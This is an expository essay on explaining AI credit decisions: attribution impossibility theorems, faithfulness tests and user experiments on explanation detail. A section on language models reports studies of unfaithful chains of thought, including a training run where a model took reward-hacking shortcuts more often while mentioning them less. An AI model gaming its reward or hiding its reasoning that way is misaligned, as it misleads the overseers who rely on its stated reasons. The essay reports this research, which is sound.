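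An applicant may only want to know whether her own score would go up or down if she earned a little more. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP can fail to reveal even this.

The reason is easiest to see when income is the only feature. Her SHAP value is then her score minus the average, 0.61 − 0.72 = −0.11. Two models can both give her a score of 0.61 and have an average of 0.72, even if the score rises with income around her level in one and falls in the other. This is possible because the average depends mostly on people who earn far more or far less than she does. She therefore can't tell from the value of −0.11 which of the two models the bank uses.

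The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the score and the average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get on its own. For any rule that uses the attribution to tell whether a model is rising or falling, the guaranteed success rates on rising and falling models add up to at most 1, the same total a coin toss achieves.

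Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. The data used for the average must include someone outside the small range of incomes in question, which is nearly always true. The model must also come from a class that includes functions made of straight pieces joined together, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The guarantee is a worst case over that whole class, so it could be too pessimistic about the models banks actually train.

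Bilodeau and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first took a family of very simple curves, $ax^n-x$ with a random value of $a$, and calculated that between a quarter and half of the time, the sign of the attribution would disagree with the true slope at one point. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (one on credit approval) and three of images. SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, performed close to chance in almost every test. On the tables, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, but not reliably, and nobody could have known in advance where they would work.

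*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions with one number per feature can fail even on extremely simple functions if the features include a single correlated group. Giving the whole group one number avoids this failure. For example, a bank might report a single attribution for income and savings together.

A less elegant remedy is to change the feature and rerun the model many times. Suppose the applicant wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose slope is at most 1. Five runs detect such an effect 92% of the time, according to Bilodeau and colleagues' formula. For ten features that change together, they estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed. A bank could easily run the model that many times, but an applicant who can only submit real applications could not.

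### Advice that has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, found a conflict between two properties that most people would want explanations to have. One is recourse, meaning that an explanation points towards a change that would get the person a good enough result, if such a change is within reach. The other is robustness, meaning that a tiny difference between two people never causes a sudden jump between their explanations.

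To apply their argument to loans, suppose a bank approves requests of up to €8,000 because they are small, and requests of €12,000 or more because it secures them against property, but refuses everything in between. Customers can change their request by at most €3,000. Someone who asks for €8,500 can succeed only by asking for less, so the explanation must give the amount a negative number. Someone who asks for €11,500 can succeed only by asking for more, so the number must be positive. If the number changes gradually between the two, it has to pass through zero. At that point, the explanation would falsely indicate that the amount doesn't matter, although every customer in this range could get a loan by changing it.

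The theorem proves that such a model exists for practically any measure of a good enough result that depends only on the model's outputs, but it doesn't prove that every model is like this. There is no conflict if the person just wants approval and the approved applications form a convex set, meaning that any application between two approved ones is also approved. The imaginary bank fails this condition because it approves €8,000 and €12,000 but refuses €10,000. Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem in most non-trivial models, since even a single squared term can cause it.

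Counterfactuals that find the closest approved case always offer recourse when it is within reach, so they cannot be robust. A customer who asks for €9,990 would be told to ask for less, and one who asks for €10,010 would be told to ask for more. Fokkema and colleagues suggest listing several or all of the options. This gives the customer more to read, but seems clearly better than hiding half of her choices.

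They also give an example from van Erven's life. When he tried to get a travel card for the Dutch railways, the system kept rejecting his photograph, and he never worked out why. The researchers built an imitation of the system that accepts a photograph only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. One rejected photograph would have been accepted with a darker background, but SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods all produced flat maps that did not show the background was the problem.

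### How far the theorems reach

These limits concern what a reader can be certain of. An explanation is uninformative in this sense if it fits too many possible models, including some very contrived ones, but the bank's own model may be well behaved. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, give some idea of how much explanations convey in practice. They pooled the explanations of many cases into one curve per feature, then added the curves to predict the model's output on new cases. On average, curves from SHAP accounted for about 80% of the variation in the outputs, and curves from LIME for 54%.

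This doesn't contradict the theorem about collecting explanations, because many SHAP charts can let someone make a good guess about the next customer even if they can't let anyone be certain. Günther and colleagues leave results about probable conclusions to future work. But an applicant has only one chart, and Selbæk and Hammer note that they measured what a formula could extract from explanations, which may be more than a person could understand.

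The proofs also assume that features are measured so finely that no two people share an exact value, but many of the facts on a loan form are yes-or-no answers or whole numbers. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP does become informative if every feature falls into a fixed number of bands and everyone in the same combination of bands gets the same score. In the example of f and g, the applicant's SHAP values are informative because they rule out a model that gives everyone a score of 0. However, they are compatible with both f and g, so she still can't predict the decision on her neighbour. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient for a useful explanation.

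The negative results are otherwise quite general. They hold even when the bank is honest and its software makes no errors, and a better chart can't add information that the numbers lack. But they cover only data in tables, so whether they extend to text and language models is an open question.

The most practical exception is side information about the model. A gradient becomes informative if the bank adds a promise about its stability, such as "within €500 of your income, this rate changes by at most 0.004 for every €100". SHAP values would likewise become informative if the bank told the applicant that the model is a tree with at most four levels. Few applicants could work out what such a statement implies, so the bank would probably have to do it for them and tell them, for example, that "any raise between €280 and €500 would get you this loan, if nothing else changes." The applicant would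 also have to trust the bank, because such promises are hard for outsiders to check.

### The case for a simple model from the start

If explanations are reliable only for simple models, the bank could use a simple model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for this before any of these theorems appeared. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If explanations agree with the model in 90% of cases, a reader can't tell whether her own case is among the other 10%. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a formal version of Rudin's claim, that any explanation simpler than the model has some error. It measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes the model or the explanation.

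That argument works best against explanations of a whole model. A local explanation can be much simpler than the model and still contain no errors if it makes no claim about anyone else. An anchor without exceptions is one example.

Rudin's best-known evidence comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was no more accurate than a model with three rules. That model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant could apply these rules to himself or a neighbour in a few seconds. The length of the COMPAS form also makes errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than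 half of all forms contain at least one error.

There is a theory of why such a small model did so well. In many datasets, very different models fit about equally well, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. This effect is a problem for explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be complete, faithful to each model and stable when engineers retrain it. In their example of a credit model, income and the ratio of debt to income could each rank first about half the time, depending only on the random numbers used in training. The theorem is about rankings for a whole model, but a bank that gave its customers such a ranking would have the same problem.

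In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses the Rashomon effect to argue for simple models. If many models are about equally good, some of them are likely to be simple. She expects this where outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical data, such as borrowers, can have different outcomes. Noise makes complicated models overfit, which pushes engineers towards simpler ones, and more of those then perform about equally well. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language, where she thinks the input mostly determines the right answer.

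On tabular data, simple models are often nearly as accurate as complex ones, though the evidence is mixed and accuracy may sometimes still require a complex model. Across Selbæk and Hammer's 13 datasets, complex models ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time on average, compared with 90.0% for a model that adds up one curve per feature. That 1.7-point difference might well matter to a large lender. In *XNNTab* (2025), the gap varied between datasets. On a score from 0 to 1, an ordinary decision tree got 0.787 on one dataset, against 0.815 for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees. On another, the tree got 0.448 and XGBoost got 0.638. A neural network designed to be interpretable reached 0.634 on that second dataset, which suggests that some of the gap arises because the simple models being compared are too crude.

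*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. Rudin thinks the extra time is worthwhile, since an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. She proposed banning black boxes for certain decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, she proposed requiring companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

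The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. A company can't easily charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy, and Rudin saw no solution except through policy, perhaps by paying a lump sum to whoever develops a model that is then made public. Companies also worry that people will game a published model. She replied that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that people can raise their credit scores only by becoming better borrowers. Her argument is persuasive when the improvement is paying off debts, but less so for fraud detection, where a published rule could show criminals what to avoid.

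If a bank's model is simple, the bank can keep it secret but tell the applicant how simple it is, which may be enough to make the explanation she receives informative.

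## Computational tests of whether explanations match the model

A bank that keeps its complex model still has to find out whether the explanations it sends are faithful. Researchers test this by explaining many of a trained model's decisions and scoring the explanations by computer. Because nobody has to read the explanations, these tests are much cheaper than experiments with people.

### Deleting the inputs that supposedly mattered

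One kind of test removes inputs and records how the output changes. Suppose an explanation ranks an applicant's twenty features by importance. A program replaces the top feature with a neutral value and runs the model, then replaces the second feature as well, and so on. According to Sarpong and Commey, if the ranking is faithful, the output should change quickly, or at least faster than it would with a random order. The reverse test, called insertion, starts with every feature at a neutral value and restores the applicant's real values in the same order. In both tests, the explanation's score is the area under the curve of the model's outputs.

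The test's result can depend on which neutral value replaces a deleted feature, as the simple model g shows. The applicant has a stable income (A = 1) and high debt (B = 0), and her score is 0. Debt carries three times as much weight as income, so a good explanation should put it first. If the program replaces features with their average of 1/2, deleting her debt moves her score by 3/8 and deleting her income moves it by only 1/8, which confirms the ranking. But if the program uses zero instead, deleting her debt changes nothing, because its value is already zero, while deleting her income moves her score by 1/4. An explanation that puts income first then does better on the test.

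Researchers who test image models face the same choice when they black out or blur pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of explanation methods on deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on this choice. A vendor's claim that one method is more faithful than another therefore means little unless the vendor states the replacement value. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that a high insertion score shows only that the chosen pixels are enough to produce the output when the program adds them in that order. The network may reach that output by a different internal route than it takes with the full image.

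### Planting a known answer

The other kind of test uses artificial data, in which researchers decide which features determine the outcome. They train a model on the data and measure how much the features in the explanation overlap with the ones they chose.

Comparing an explanation with a planted answer assumes that the model learned the intended features. In artificial loan data, for example, income alone might determine repayment, while spending follows income closely. A network could then predict repayment very well from spending alone, and a faithful explanation would name spending. That explanation would pass a deletion test, because replacing the spending figure changes the output, but it would fail the comparison with the planted answer. An explanation that named income would fail the deletion test and pass the comparison. Baer and colleagues note that high accuracy doesn't guarantee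 that a model uses the intended features, and that critics object to a fixed ground truth because it doesn't take the actual model into account.

Deletion tests can also be wrong. If a model approves anyone with either a stable income or low debt, deleting one of these changes nothing for someone who has both, although the planted answer correctly lists both. So when the two kinds of test disagree about an explanation, that alone doesn't show which test is wrong. This question rarely comes up for real loans, because nobody has a ground truth to compare with.

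### When methods disagree

Without a ground truth, researchers can still compare several explanations of the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had encountered conflicting explanations. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable.

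Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to a range of models. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. In those cases, features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with twenty features. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same position to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For images, agreement depended on what the methods ranked. LIME and SHAP ranked patches almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

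The methods measure different things, so they can disagree and both be right. In g, the gradient for low debt is +3/4, because clearing the applicant's debts would raise her score. The SHAP value is −3/8, because her debts lower her score relative to the average. This difference probably explains part of the conflicting results, since plain gradients consistently disagreed with Integrated Gradients, which, like SHAP, measures contributions relative to a baseline.

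But practitioners had no good way to tell whether explanations conflicted because they answered different questions or because one was wrong. When Krishna and colleagues showed them conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to choose. An applicant who receives a single explanation won't know that there were others to choose from.

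*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but explanations that agree can still all be wrong. Günther and colleagues note that a provider can even develop a model so that its explanations always look harmless.

### Different reasons from the same method

Even a single method can give different explanations for the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same person. Exact SHAP values usually take too long to calculate, so the software estimates them from a random sample of other people, often 100, which can change between runs. In the paper's example, a model refuses a loan to a woman named Alice with high confidence. One run gives the amount of credit, her existing credit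 lines and the length of the loan as the three main factors, while another gives her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

Alice's case is extreme. On the German credit data it comes from, a neural network's usual top feature kept first place in about 96–97% of runs. The top feature was much less stable on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features each. It differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs, and a better sampling method reduced this only to 32.0%.

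The SHAP values changed little by the researchers' measure. Their order probably changed so often because several features had similar values, so a small shift was enough to swap them. This affects how much detail the bank should send, because a chart of all ten values would look much the same after every run, while a letter that gave only "the main reason" might change.

The reasons could change from run to run even when confidence in the prediction was high, and reasons that stayed stable weren't necessarily right. When the software replaced the random sample with a summary of typical borrowers, repeated runs agreed much better. But in 78% to 90% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those calculated with the full data by more than the researchers' benchmark. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results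 vary. One of their runs took about 24 hours for 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds each, so a bank could easily repeat the calculation for a refused applicant.

A related complaint is that two almost identical applicants can get the same decision with very different explanations. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) considers this unavoidable when a simple explanation approximates a complicated model, though he gives no figures for how often it happens. Such a difference isn't always an error, since Fokkema and colleagues proved that explanations offering recourse must sometimes change abruptly between similar applicants. That result doesn't apply to Alice's case, because her data stayed the same.

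### Language models that write their own reasons

A bank could also give the application to a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, and ask for a decision with reasons. The applicant would get fluent sentences instead of a chart, but the model generates them word by word, and nothing in that process requires them to describe the calculation behind the refusal. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer but may leave out other things that influenced it.

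Researchers often test for this by planting a cause for the model's answer. *CRoS* (2026) takes questions that a model answers correctly, adds a hint towards a wrong answer and picks out the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4. The written solution looked like ordinary working, but an analysis of the model's internals showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 to arrive at 4.

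Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that affected language models' loan decisions but went unmentioned in their reasoning. They gave seven models pairs of invented applications that differed in one respect, then checked whether the reasoning used that difference to justify the decision. In one pair, one sentence about religious affiliation reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the two decisions differed. Gemma 3 27B favoured applications written in a formal tone by 4.4 points, also mostly without citing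 the tone.

These effects are small, and all seven models date from 2025. Each version of an application got only one response, so some of the reversals may have been due to chance. In those cases religion had no influence, and the explanations were right not to mention it. The 12.4% figure could therefore make the model look somewhat worse than it is. But chance is unlikely to explain a consistent tilt over 2,500 pairs.

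Mentioning an attribute doesn't show that an explanation matches the model either. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background and then dismissed it as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The test counts this as citing the attribute, whether or not the background affected the decision.

A model's stated reasons can also be skewed when its decisions are not. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested language models on real American mortgage applications that didn't state the applicant's race. One model, made by Mistral, reached almost the same decisions for applicants from minority areas as for others, but it gave applicants from minority areas more reasons for refusal, and different ones. Telling models to avoid bias made them more likely to give these applicants the reason "Other", which is very hard to contest.

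Training a model not to write objectionable reasoning may remove mentions of a behaviour without stopping it. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examined the effect of training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over one training run, words associated with shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

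This was a small run that wasn't part of any product and didn't involve loans. But a bank that penalised its model for mentioning religion could plausibly get the same result, a model that still uses religion to make decisions but no longer mentions it in its stated reasons.

### Predicting the model from its reasons

Planted hints are becoming less useful as a test, because newer models are less likely to follow them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used forward simulation instead, with language models in place of human readers. They asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a person earns over $50,000, along with an explanation. Another model then predicted the first one's answer on a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is

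$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, they remove a third of the errors, so the gain is one third. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations contained some information about its behaviour.

Little of that information seems to come from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and it fell less for the four other families. They take the drop as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems fair, but roughly nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model.

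Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model that gave them, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Hidden social bias doesn't seem to be the main source of such failures, however. In the income task, the failures were more likely when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex or race did.

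Before sending a customer a model's explanation of what change would reverse its decision, a bank could have a program make that change and check the result. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested language models' explanations of their own decisions this way. Larger models were right more often. Prompting models with rationales produced smaller changes, closer to the ones people would pick, but these were less likely to reverse the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests may not suit language models, because removing a comma can change an answer. If so, a reversed decision may have little to do with the reason given.

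None of these scores measures what the applicant understands. The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study were language models, which may get more out of an explanation than she would, and a deletion test involves no reader. If the bank switches to a method with a higher faithfulness score, she may misread the new chart just as she misread the old one. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people predicted the AI's decisions no better when the colouring was 70% correct than when it was 55% correct.

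## Experiments that vary the amount of detail

Researchers can test whether extra detail helps lay readers by randomly assigning people to explanations of the same decisions at different levels of detail, then comparing how much each group understood. Unlike interviews or surveys, this design can show that the detail caused a difference. However, the participants are mostly paid volunteers with nothing at stake. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people probably don't read explanations closely when the AI's suggestion confirms what they already thought. Someone who has just been refused a loan has more reason to read closely, so experiments may underestimate how much detail people in that position could use.

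### Faithfulness, completeness and length

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), one of the earlier experiments, cast doubt on the idea that a moderate amount of detail is safest. The researchers built a working music recommender and gave 17 people without a computing background up to eight songs each, with paper sheets explaining the choices. The system chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose the songs. To vary faithfulness, the researchers described a sample of the real trees, a single tree that approximated them, or a rule with only one feature. To vary completeness, they changed how many similar listeners the sheets listed, and whether the sheets included the system's confidence and a flowchart of the whole process.

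The researchers scored each person from 0 to 10, based on how many correct and incorrect statements they made about the recommender. They had expected medium faithfulness and medium completeness to work best, because the fullest version might overload people. But three of the four highest scores came from people with the fullest version, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. People with faithful but incomplete explanations also did badly. People who saw the one-feature rules trusted their explanations least, and one of them couldn't see why loudness kept appearing on the sheets. But each group had only four or five members, so the experiment is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

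Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied a narrower question with many more participants in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* They ran six experiments with 100 recruits each. Participants read a set of rules about what an alien likes to eat, or which medicine it needs, and checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. The rules were about aliens so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

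Each extra line of rules added 3.8 seconds to the time people took on recipes and 3.3 seconds on medicines, so ten lines took about half a minute longer than two. Each newly defined term added more, 8.4 seconds on recipes and 4.6 on medicines. One set of rules, for example, defined "windy" on its own line and used the word further down. When such conditions were written out in full wherever they applied, people were 15 seconds faster on recipes and 12 on medicines, and they liked those rules better. A bank should therefore probably write "you missed two payments last year" in a letter instead of defining "adverse payment history" in one paragraph and using it in another.

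Accuracy hardly changed with length, but the design of the experiments weakens this evidence. Narayanan and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which removed between 12 and 30 people from each experiment. Those excluded may have included the people most likely to struggle with ten lines of rules. Participants also only had to check a rule they could see, which is easier than predicting a network's decision from a chart.

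How long people take to use an explanation depends partly on its wording and layout. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small devices. People acted faster with short, structured explanations than with ordinary text, and they reported understanding the AI equally well.

### Letting people try the model

The bank could give the applicant a web page where she can change her income and debts and watch the decision change, instead of sending her a longer letter. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on 199 online workers with an algorithm for university admissions. The algorithm used fifteen attributes of each student to choose one of four decisions, from strong reject to strong accept.

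A control group saw only the list of attributes. The other four groups saw student profiles with the algorithm's decisions. Two of these groups could edit the profiles and see the new decision, while the other two could only browse. In each pair, one group also saw the algorithm's inner workings, a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up. Everyone then answered twelve questions, such as which of two changes would most improve a student's chances. The averages were:

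- 4.6 correct answers in the control group
- 5.2 for browsing alone, which was not a significant improvement
- 6.0 for browsing with the bar chart
- 6.9 for editing alone
- 7.5 for editing with the bar chart

Both features helped, and people seem to have learned more from experimenting with a model whose workings were hidden than from being shown the workings. Those who could edit profiles took almost five minutes longer than those who could only browse, and rated their own understanding about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. The bar chart improved test scores without raising these ratings, perhaps because it made people notice how complicated the algorithm was. The university might therefore have dropped the chart if it had relied on a satisfaction survey.

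Cheng and colleagues' algorithm was a weighted sum, so one chart could show all of its workings. A newer experiment suggests that interaction also helps with a neural network, whose workings don't fit into one chart. Xuan and colleagues showed 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI, a network's decisions on requests for a higher credit limit. Half received SHAP charts and half received ICE curves. Each half had three groups. The first got only the explanation. The second could also question a chatbot, which answered from the explanation and told them when it didn't contain the answer. The third had a chatbot that did the same and then fetched another explanation that did contain it.

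The three groups answered 49%, 61% and 76% of the test questions correctly with SHAP charts, and 40%, 49% and 72% with ICE curves. Sessions with the better chatbot lasted about six minutes longer than sessions without a chatbot. However, the correct answer to six of the ten questions was that the explanation didn't provide the information, which is what the chatbots were meant to teach people. On the four questions that could be answered from the SHAP charts, accuracy rose only from 68% without a chatbot to 80% with the better one, and it was almost as high with the simpler one.

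These gains might come from the extra six minutes rather than the conversation, because no group spent that time rereading. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) included such a control group. A third of its 60 participants, none of whom had taken part in research on explainable AI, spent 15 minutes studying the explanations, while the rest discussed them with a chatbot for about as long. The researchers concluded that their own chatbot improved people's understanding, but they tested this by asking participants to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers, which is very different from what a refused applicant needs to do.

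More information alone doesn't seem to be enough to correct misunderstandings. Before their main experiment, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had misread a single explanation and then gave them a dashboard with several. The additional explanations did not reliably correct their mistakes.

### Exact figures and what they mean

If a chart shows −0.09 for the applicant's debts, she still has to work out whether that is a lot. According to fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of memory and decision-making, people store information both verbatim, as the exact figure, and as a gist, its bottom-line meaning. The theory predicts that they decide mainly on the gist. For the applicant, the gist might be that her debts were the main reason for the refusal.

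*Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (2024) tested the theory on 205 online workers. The workers judged whether a web page belonged to a coordinated misinformation campaign, using a tool that reports statistics on how the page spread through social media, such as the share of posts from the most active accounts. Some participants read a tutorial on how the tool calculates each number. The others read the same tutorial followed by a section, "The Bottom Line", on how to interpret high and low numbers.

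Each person judged one of three pages. Among those who had read the extra section, ratings of the page that was clearly not part of a campaign differed more from ratings of the other two. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared of 0.04). The section also made people more inclined to think the third page, where the evidence was mixed, was part of a campaign. A simple message can therefore make a borderline case, such as the applicant's, look clearer than it is.

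The experiment supports putting a sentence next to each number to explain what it means. It does not show that a gist can replace exact figures, because the people who received the gist also had the figures, and they had more to read than the others.

### More detail and lower scores

The clearest evidence that detail can do harm comes from recruitment. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested 410 HR managers in Germany on a copy of a commercial dashboard that ranks job candidates. The managers first saw the dashboard without explanations, then with one of three additions: a list of important features, a counterfactual under the heading "What if?", or "ranking criteria", which described what is generally essential to the model's rankings. After each version, they judged five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills", by answering "yes",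 "no" or "you can't tell".

The ranking criteria made managers worse at this, however much they thought they knew about AI. Among those who rated their knowledge as low, the average fell from 2.73 correct answers to 2.17. It fell from 2.68 to 2.20 in the middle group and from 2.48 to 2.04 in the highest. Random guessing would average 1.67, so the criteria removed roughly half of the managers' advantage over guessing. The same managers rated the dashboard higher with the criteria (3.11) than without them (2.85) on a five-point scale covering trust, clarity and usefulness.

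Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, so fatigue could explain some of the decline. It can't explain all of it, because fatigue would have affected all three groups, and only the ranking criteria lowered scores at every level of knowledge. The extra text may also have led people to answer "yes" or "no" when the dashboard still didn't give them enough information to tell.

Counterfactuals lowered scores from 2.93 to 2.36 among managers with little knowledge of AI and made no reliable difference to the others. The list of features produced the only large gain, from 1.98 to 3.35 among managers who rated their knowledge as high. Some of that gain was probably due to their unusually low starting score, since managers in the other two groups who also rated their knowledge as high scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same plain dashboard. Kalff and Simbeck suspect a bias in the group that started at 1.98.

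Extra detail can also make no difference. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, showed 271 people how a system recommends a restaurant to a group of five friends. Participants got no explanation, one sentence, or the same sentence with a bar chart. They then completed six tasks, which included predicting the next recommendation and spotting wrong ones. Neither their scores nor their ratings of their own understanding depended on the explanation. The researchers had preregistered the predictions that explanations would help and that the chart would help most.

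The rule the system used to combine the friends' ratings did matter. Everyone could see all those ratings in a table, so an attentive participant could work out a simple rule without help, and a sentence saying that the restaurant had the highest total would add little. A bank's customer has no such table of other applicants, so the result is a poor guide to what an explanation could do for her. But it is a reminder that the simplicity of the rule can matter more than the quality of the explanation.

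### More precise explanations

Detail can also mean precision. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as an income between €200 and €500 a month higher, instead of a single value. The applicant could tell from the range whether €400 more would be enough. A single value wouldn't show this, even though it might seem more precise.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two using an AI that predicted Dutch house prices from ten features. They divided 236 online workers into four groups, which saw interval counterfactuals, ordinary counterfactuals, SHAP values or no explanation. Participants first estimated 20 prices while seeing the AI's prediction and any explanation their group received. The interval group's errors were 0.16 standard deviations smaller than those of the group without explanations. The other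 two groups' errors were smaller by 0.12 and 0.10, but these differences were not statistically significant.

The results don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that intervals are superior. When they compared the three kinds of explanation with one another, they found no significant differences. Participants then had to predict the AI's estimate for each of 20 new houses before seeing it, a form of forward simulation, and none of the explanations helped. In a final round, people could let the AI make the estimate or make it themselves, and the interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations did. The AI was usually more accurate than the participants, so the interval group may have made better estimates in the first round simply because they followed it more closely.

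People may also mistake precision for quality. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) examined explanations made up of example images. Suppose the bank's app rejects the applicant's photograph of her identity card and shows her five other photographs that the network treated as similar. If all five cards are lying on the same kitchen table, the match looks impressively exact, but the network could be reacting to the table.

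In the experiment, 59 people rated a simulated AI that judged whether someone near a railway line was in danger. Five example images accompanied each decision. In some sets, all five matched the original image in a relevant respect, such as the person's distance from the track, and in others only two or three did. The researchers also varied whether all five or only two or three shared the original's background, which had nothing to do with the danger. An AI whose examples all share that background may have learned to recognise the place, and so could fail elsewhere. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity raises this doubt.

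People noticed the relevant features. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the AI 60.1 when the distance always matched and 48.5 when it varied. The ratings were 55.0 when the background always matched and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 68% of participants were indifferent to the background, 24% preferred it to match, and 8.5% gave better ratings when it varied. When the distance varied, people gave higher ratings on average if the background always matched.

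Müller and Klausing asked how well the AI had done its job, not what it had learned, so some participants may have noticed the repeated background and decided it did no harm in that case. Even so, a bank can't count on its customers to spot a flaw in the model just because the explanation shows it.

### A "sweet spot" at two factors

Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024) do propose a number in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*. They asked 280 people to rate explanations of a small neural network's credit decisions. Each explanation mentioned one, two or three features and took one of three forms. Plain explanations gave reasons ("because X"), counterfactuals described what would have changed the decision, and complex counterfactuals added a change that would not have helped ("even if X").

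Participants rated explanations with one feature understandable less than 75% of the time, compared with over 80% for two or three features, and two did slightly better than three. The researchers describe this as a sweet spot. But participants were more likely to say an explanation had enough detail as the number of features grew, from about 35% of the time for one feature to 50% for two and 60% for three.

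There is also no clear peak at two features when the three forms are separated. Plain explanations became more understandable with every added feature, counterfactuals changed little with the number of features, and complex counterfactuals became less understandable as they grew. The overall peak comes from averaging these different patterns. Liedeker and colleagues tested no more than three features and didn't test whether anyone had understood the explanations.

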